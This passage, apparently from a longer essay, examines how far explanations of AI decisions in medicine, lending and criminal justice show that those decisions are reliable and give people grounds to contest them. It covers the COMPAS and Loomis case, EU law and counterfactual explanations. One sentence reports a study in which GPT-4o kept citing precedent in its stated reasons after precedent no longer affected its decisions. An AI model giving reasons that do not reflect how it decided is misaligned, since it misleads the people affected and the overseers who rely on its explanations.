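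The result also doesn't show that age and previous convictions belong to the explanatory structure of crime, because the outcome was a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. Someone who lives in a heavily policed district may have both a longer record and a higher chance of another arrest than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

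Medicine provides a clearer case of deep networks with access to a surface cue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Patients with pneumonia accounted for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Recognising the hospital would therefore help a network a lot in predicting the diagnosis.

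The researchers found that a network could identify the hospital system from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. To see how useful this cue is, take one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, both chosen at random from the combined collection. The probability that a model gives the first a higher score is called the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the numbers of X-rays in the study, about 92% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the others. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and tosses a coin when both come from the same place, has an AUC of roughly

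$$0.92 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.92 \times 0.20 + 0.08 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86 .$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which uses no information from the lungs. Their network, trained on X-rays from both systems, reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. Heatmaps also highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image, and these markers differ between hospitals.

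Some of the drop may have come from differences in patients or in how the hospitals recorded diagnoses, so the study does not measure exactly how much the network relied on identifying the hospital. Still, its high score on familiar hospitals was a poor guide to its performance at a new one. Adding data from a second hospital also created a new cue, because the two hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia.

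### A trial that did not need an explanation

A hospital can find out whether a system helps its patients without knowing what the network relies on. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. Two radiologists read the mammograms of one group in the usual way, while radiologists worked with an AI system for the other group.

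Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. The remaining cancers in each group were found between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI, although the difference was not statistically significant.

The cancers found between screenings matter because a higher detection rate can be misleading. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of those would raise the detection rate without helping anyone. If the AI had gained its extra detections by overlooking faster-growing tumours, more cancers should have appeared between screenings, but they did not.

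The trial tested radiologists and AI together under working conditions and compared the results with ordinary care. Nobody had to explain why the system marked a particular mammogram. The trial is much stronger evidence of reliability than a held-out test of the network alone. However, it does not show that the network learned what makes tissue cancerous. If the network relied partly on some feature of the Swedish machines, it could still have done well in the trial, but a hospital with other machines would need its own evidence.

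### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2019) argues for a different safeguard in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. One of her examples is a complete model for predicting whether police will arrest a person again within two years. It applies the first rule that fits:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
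2. If the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. Anyone can apply it by hand, so a defendant can check how an error in the record affects the prediction without an expert or a computer. Suppose a 22-year-old's record lists two previous offences, one of which was committed by someone else. The second rule predicts an arrest. Once the record is corrected, the fourth rule applies instead and the prediction changes.

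Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they cannot be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader usually can't tell whether their case is one of them.

She also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure, the best simple models often do as well as complicated ones. She reasons that if many different models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is probably among them. She therefore proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

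A readable model can reveal problems that a test of accuracy misses. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a readable model trained on the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk.

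The pattern was real, because doctors had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using it to send such patients home could have killed them. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern and decided not to use the network. Testing it on held-out patients could not have revealed the problem, since those patients had received the same care.

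A person had to recognise that the asthma rule was dangerous, so the safety of a readable model depends on the people who check it. The four rules above are also open to objection. They treat a 19-year-old man with no record as likely to be arrested, but not a 19-year-old woman with no record. The rules may depend on surface regularities as much as any network does, but a defendant, a judge or a legislator can see what they depend on and argue about it.

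### When the inputs have no readable features

The strongest reply to Rudin concerns images and text. A rule about the brightness of pixel 412 doesn't make sense to a reader the way a rule about age does. Rudin points to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. The explanation for a bird's label might then be that its head looks like the head in a known example. The reader can see which parts were compared, but a deep network still calculates how similar they are, and it might be responding to texture or to a pattern that people cannot see.

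In 2026 researchers extended a related idea to language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They first labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts. They then trained the model with an extra layer for these concepts just before the output. In simplified form, the score for a possible next token $y$ is

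$$S_y = \sum_k c_k\,w_{k,y} + r_y$$

where $c_k$ is how strongly concept $k$ is active, $w_{k,y}$ is its weight for that token and $r_y$ is the part that no labelled concept accounts for. The sum is exact, so it describes the last step of the computation faithfully, unlike a post-hoc approximation. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change the output.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because of that difference in computation, the comparison does not show how much readability itself reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues measured this separately by training models of different sizes with and without the concept layer. The layer reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately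 and relied less on the unexplained part.

The concept layer makes only the last step readable. A transformer with billions of parameters still determines how active each concept is. If a model rated a defendant as dangerous and a concept such as "violence" made a large contribution, the sum would show that the concept mattered, but not whether a conviction for assault or the name of a neighbourhood had activated it. Steerling-8B can also trace its outputs to words in the input, which may help to distinguish the two.

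Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but objects that a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts from documents, such as income, residency and employment status in a benefit application. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities for how they depend on one another, would then do the reasoning. Experts would specify the diagram in advance, and an applicant could dispute a particular fact or link.

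This is an untested design, and Leonelli describes the translation from ordinary language into the diagram's variables as its most uncertain part. A language model might, for example, record seasonal work as permanent employment. The applicant could at least see that entry and correct it, which is much harder when the same mistake is inside a network.

### Accuracy against readability

If a readable model is less accurate, insisting on it means making more mistakes. In the Swedish trial, AI support raised the share of cancers found at screening by almost seven percentage points. Nobody has a short list of rules that can do the same job of reading mammograms. A hospital that refused to use any system it could not read would miss those cancers at screening, and the women whose cancers it found later might not think the transparency was worth the delay.

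London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has never required such explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible medical theories have also led doctors to use treatments that did not help. London concludes that careful tests of whether a system is accurate and beneficial should count for more than an account of how it works.

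The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Rudin's proposal applies where a readable model performs equally well, as one apparently does on data like those from Broward County, while London's argument applies where a good test of outcomes is possible, as in breast cancer screening. The asthma case shows that records of past patients can be a poor test, because they contain only outcomes under the treatment those patients received. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk might have exposed the mistake, but only by endangering patients with asthma.

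### Why a trial is harder in justice

For measuring reliability, breast cancer screening has two advantages that courts lack. Reading a mammogram does not change whether the woman has a tumour at the time. If radiologists miss a tumour that later grows, doctors will usually find it, and researchers can count the miss.

Judges detain some defendants before trial, and nobody can observe whether those people would have committed a crime if released. Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants and detain the other 400, and a risk score is right about 390 of those released (65%). Its accuracy for the whole group could be anywhere from 39%, if it is wrong about everyone detained, to 79%, if it is right about all of them. Records of more defendants from the same courts would not narrow this range. Judges also tend to release people who seem less dangerous, so the score may not work equally well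 for those they detain.

The decision also helps cause the outcome. A person who spends weeks in jail may lose a job or a home, which can make a later offence more likely. A high score may lead to closer supervision, which will uncover more violations. In both cases the score looks accurate partly because people acted on it. If supervision instead prevents an offence, an accurate warning will look like a false alarm. The same thing happened with asthma, which is dangerous but looked protective because patients who had it received good care.

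Predictions of court judgments are also harder to check than diagnoses. A biopsy can show that a radiologist was wrong, but no similar test can show whether South Dakota's standard required a judge to apply Nebraska law. The only available label is another legal opinion, and a model that perfectly reproduces past decisions will reproduce their mistakes.

Randomised trials in courts are still possible. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. In the early data, showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Such a trial can show whether a score changes what happens in a court, but not what the detained defendants would have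 done if released. Its results can also be hard to judge. If judges who saw the score detained more people and arrests then fell, someone would still have to decide whether the drop justified the extra time in jail.

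## The right to an explanation and the power to contest

A randomised trial can show a court how a risk score performs overall, but it doesn't help a defendant whose own score is wrong. The defendant has to find the mistake and give the court a reason to correct it. European law entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions, while American defendants depend mostly on general rules of fair procedure. Even an accurate, clear explanation can be of little use for getting a decision reversed.

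### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person consents, or a law with its own safeguards authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

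In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what this information must include. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles used to produce the assessment from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

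The Court thus came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. But Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual that isn't guaranteed to be the closest one can leave open how a flexible model treats all other cases.

These rights also fit criminal justice badly. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a judge normally makes the final decision on bail. The Court has read the article broadly, holding in 2023 that a credit score can itself be the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But the GDPR doesn't apply when police, prosecutors and criminal courts process data to investigate or punish crimes. A separate directive covers that work, and its article on automated decisions guarantees human intervention but doesn't mention a right to contest.

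The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output may ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human makes the decision. The Act's high-risk uses include police assessments of the risk that someone will reoffend, and systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Article 86 does not give the person a right to test the system or to have the decision changed.

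Since February 2025, the Act has banned predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. The duties for high-risk uses in policing and justice, such as documentation, accuracy and human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the delayed chapter, so it still starts in August 2026. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in the delayed chapter, so it is doubtful whether a defendant can use Article 86 yet.

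### Loomis and the stalled federal rule

In the United States, the leading case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after a drive-by shooting, and the sentencing judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk score. Loomis argued that this denied him due process because the company that developed COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he could not challenge the score's scientific validity.

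The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records used for the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports containing the score to warn that the formula is secret and that the score describes groups, not individuals.

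Checking the inputs is a safeguard, but Loomis could not see how much each one counted. Even if he had found an error, he could not have shown that correcting it would lower his score.

Federal judges have been considering a related problem at trials. The rules of evidence already require an expert witness who relies on an AI system to use reliable methods, but they set no such requirement for a witness who only operated the system. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

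The judiciary's proposed solution, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output presented without an expert. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes mixed public comments. Some commentators thought the rule premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said that prosecutors were already using such evidence. The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, as well as fair notice to the other side.

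The committee did not yet recommend adopting the proposed rule. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June the body above it sent the proposal back for further study. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

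Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, because Wisconsin has its own rules of evidence, and even in federal courts the federal rules mostly do not apply to sentencing or bail.

### Understanding, changing and contesting a decision

Suppose a defendant, Anna, is awaiting trial in a court that detains anyone whose estimated chance of missing a court date is above 30%. A model estimates Anna's chance at 34%, so the judge detains her. The explanation she receives is that the estimate would have been below 30% if she had held a steady job.

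This explanation, if accurate, helps Anna understand the decision. It may also help her get a different result next time, by finding an employer who will promise her work. Researchers call this second use recourse. It takes for granted that the model was right to treat her as a risk. If Anna thinks the court was wrong to detain her and wants to contest the decision, she will find nothing in the explanation about whether it was correct.

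In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) add that recourse and contestation usually need different information. An explanation for recourse should mention something the person can change, such as employment, while a challenge often depends on something they cannot change, such as race or age. Huang and Grote also separate both uses from justifying the use of a model at all, which concerns everyone it might be used to judge. The developers and the authority have to show that the model is reliable, but a person who challenges a single decision has the burden of finding the error.

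### Why an odd explanation is not enough

An explanation can conflict with common sense, as when a loan applicant learns that the bank would have accepted her if she had asked for more money. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that, contrary to what many scholars have assumed, such a conflict gives people weak grounds for a challenge, because it shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near the person's case.

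Their argument compares three decisions:

$$\hat d = 1 \text{ if } \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau, \qquad d = 1 \text{ if } p(x) > \tau, \qquad d^* = y$$

The actual decision $\hat d$ uses the model's estimate $\hat p$ and the recorded data $\tilde x$. The decision $d$ uses the true probability $p$ and the correct data $x$, with the same threshold $\tau$. The decision $d^*$ is what the decision-maker would do if it knew $y$, the fact it is trying to predict, such as whether an applicant will repay. If $\hat d$ differs from $d$, the decision-maker has departed from its own standard of acceptable risk, and the person has a strong case for reversal.

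Suppose each loan applicant has a single feature between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability of repayment. The bank accepts applicants whose estimated probability is above 0.5. For features below 0.5, its faulty model doubles the true probability. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. The closest counterfactuals lie just above 0.25. For example, an applicant at 0.26 gets an estimate of 0.52 and receives a loan.

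The applicant at 0.2 might object that the bank should treat two such similar people alike. She is right, but the bank's mistake was accepting the other person, whose chance of repaying is only 26%. Her own refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues construct similar cases for LIME and for anchors, in which an explanation conflicts with a correct rule of thumb even though the decision about the person is right.

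They also found such a conflict in real credit data. A decision tree that they had deliberately let overfit refused an applicant who asked for 1,344, but would have accepted the same person if they had asked for 1,382. The tree classified about 68% of test cases correctly, slightly less than the 70% it would have got by accepting everyone, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is in practice.

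Such a conflict can be evidence that a decision is wrong, though the theorems establish that it is not proof. If two people should receive the same decision and only one was accepted, the bank has misjudged one of them. Without further information, the chance that it misjudged the refused applicant is probably well above the model's usual error rate. But it is hard to know when similar people should receive the same decision, because any threshold separates some people who are almost identical, and the two decisions can both be correct.

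### One bail decision and three grounds for reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence that could, by the decision-maker's own standards, justify reversing a decision. Their examples come from lending and exam cheating, but Anna's case can show how each kind of evidence would work for bail.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Suppose the provider trains the model 100 times, varying only choices that nobody has a good reason to prefer, such as the random seed. All 100 models are about equally accurate, but 60 of them put Anna above the 30% threshold and 40 put her below it. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. If the right decision is to release her, 60 models are wrong, and if it is to detain her, 40 are wrong. The training procedure therefore had at least a 40% chance of producing a model that misjudges her:

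$$P(\hat d \neq d) \;\ge\; \min(0.6,\ 0.4) = 0.4 .$$

This bound applies before anyone knows which model the court will use, so it is weaker than it looks for someone already in detention. If detaining Anna is right, the 40 models that would have released her are mistaken, and the model that detained her was correct. The disagreement between the models does not show whether detaining her is right. The court could also let the 100 models vote, and she would stay in detention.

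Anna can show that her detention depended on something as arbitrary as a random seed. That is a good reason for a judge to disregard the score and reconsider her case, but not by itself a reason to release her. Even if all 100 models agreed, that would not prove them right, because they might all have learned the same surface regularity, such as a link between missed court dates and living in a heavily policed district.

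If the provider trained only two models, they would agree about Anna 52% of the time, and nobody would then notice the problem. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want providers to sample at random from the plausible models, without regard to the person's data.

**Wrong input data.** Suppose Anna's record lists two missed court dates, but one belongs to another woman with the same name. When the court runs the model again with one missed date, the estimate falls from 34% to 26%. This is the strongest of the three grounds, because the court can reject her challenge only by doubting the model it relied on to detain her. Anna needs to see her data, prove the correct value and have someone run the model again, but she doesn't need to understand the model. If the estimate had fallen only to 31%, the decision would have stood despite the error.

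**Neglected facts.** Finally, suppose Anna did miss both dates, as recorded, but she was in hospital each time and has the papers to prove it. The model has no field for the reason someone missed court. Imagine 100 defendants with the same recorded data as Anna, of whom 34 would miss court if released. Twenty of the 100 have a documented medical reason for every earlier absence, and only 3 of those 20 would miss court. The estimate of 34% is correct for the whole group, but for defendants with papers like Anna's the figure is 15%, well below the threshold.

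Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that one should judge on all the available evidence, and offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which fits only a threshold of 50%. A court that detains people at a threshold of 30% is in effect treating a wrongful release as more than twice as bad as a wrongful detention. With those weights, more evidence reduces the expected harm from mistakes, but not necessarily their number.

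In practice nobody would know the 15% figure, because no one has trained a model on hospital papers. Anna would have to persuade the judge that her papers matter enough, as defendants have always had to do. She also cannot prove that the prediction was wrong, because her detention prevents anyone from observing whether she would have come to court. A student accused of cheating, by contrast, is disputing a past event, and old drafts of the essay may settle it. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that honest people and decision-makers want the same outcome, but they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. For example, a defendant who plans to flee would also produce hospital papers.

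They argue that people in Europe may already have rights to all three kinds of evidence under the GDPR. The legal basis is firmest for evidence of wrong data, since the GDPR lets people obtain their data and have errors corrected. The right to express a point of view could cover neglected facts. The claim that people are entitled to know how far equally good models disagree is weaker, because it relies partly on a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) about using appropriate statistical procedures and minimising errors.

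### What counterfactuals can contribute

Huang and Grote accept many of these difficulties but set a lower standard for contestability. They consider a decision contestable if the person has information that can serve as a basis for demanding its reversal. The information must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong. Counterfactuals can help people meet this standard.

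A counterfactual gives the clearest grounds for a challenge in cases of discrimination. If a model would have offered an applicant an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds to contest the decision, even if one more year of experience would also have been enough and was a smaller change. Usually a counterfactual alone is not enough. Kyle Behm, an American applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen people for low-skilled jobs. A counterfactual could have shown that he was denied an interview because of his test results, but he would still have had to show that his illness affected the results and was irrelevant to the work.

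Counterfactuals can also show that a generally sound pattern does not fit a particular person. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense because vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But the patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to identify which assumption to challenge, if he knows enough medicine to recognise it. Anna could use her hospital papers in a similar way if she learned from an explanation that the missed court dates had been decisive.

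Still, Huang and Grote are pessimistic for now. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, and an organisation can choose to disclose a harmless one. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking every combination of the relevant features, which means 31 combinations for five yes/no features and 1,023 for ten. Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data, since it is much simpler to show people their records and ask whether the records are correct.

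Huang and Grote's solution is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or extract private information about others. Case workers also cost money, and Huang and Grote do not say how much spending is reasonable.

### A right to test the system

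In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes making such access a legal right. People could submit changed inputs, see whether the outcome changes and use the results in an appeal, without filing a lawsuit or seeing the model's internals. In high-stakes cases, a licensed representative would do the testing.

To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions and recorded how much evidence the challengers had obtained about the system.

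| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the decided cases, challengers with some access won 93% of the time, and those with none won 9% of the time. All six challenges that failed despite full access involved online platforms that American law shields from liability, so evidence is not enough if the law doesn't recognise the claim.

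Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects selection, since people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence and to continue. It therefore does not show that access helps challengers win. The coding may also have widened the difference. Stewart coded every case alone and, in borderline ones, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with a good case are more likely to do. Only 11 of the decided cases had no access at all.

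An American employment case shows that an applicant can test an automated system without seeing its code. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after a federal agency accused it of automatically rejecting older applicants. According to the agency's complaint, one applicant applied twice with the same details except for her date of birth. The company rejected her under her real age and offered her an interview under the younger one. Her two applications were in effect a counterfactual test of whether age changed the decision.

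The same right would let Anna show that the wrongly recorded court date mattered, but it would not help with her hospital papers, because no input exists for them. She needs a judge who will consider those papers and has the authority to depart from the score.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations also affect whether people try to contest a decision. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

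Average confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and to 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. Explanations seem to have increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust.

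Participants responded to imagined rulings and reported on a questionnaire whether they intended to appeal, so the results don't show how many would actually do so. Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale. The effect may also be welcome if people appeal less because they correctly see that a ruling was sound, which saves them and the courts a lot of trouble. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the value of contestation in correcting errors from its value in respecting people's dignity, and an honest explanation might serve both.

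The reported measures do not include whether people could tell a mistaken ruling from a correct one. That matters because an explanation can be clear and courteous without containing anything that would expose an error. Two models can have identical SHAP scores for one case yet treat other cases differently. In Posner and Saran's study, GPT-4o kept citing precedent in its reasons after precedent had stopped affecting its decisions. A general account of how a system works is even less likely to reveal that a clerk entered someone else's missed court date.

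Suppose courts issue 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the people affected would appeal if they received no explanation. If an uninformative explanation lowers this to 40% regardless of whether the ruling is right, 90 fewer people appeal against correct rulings and 10 fewer appeal against wrong ones. The courts would see more trust and fewer appeals, and might conclude that their explanations were effective. An informative explanation should affect the two groups differently, making people with a wrong ruling more likely to appeal. Researchers could test for this by planting an error in some of the imagined cases, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, and comparing explanations that reveal the error with explanations that do not.
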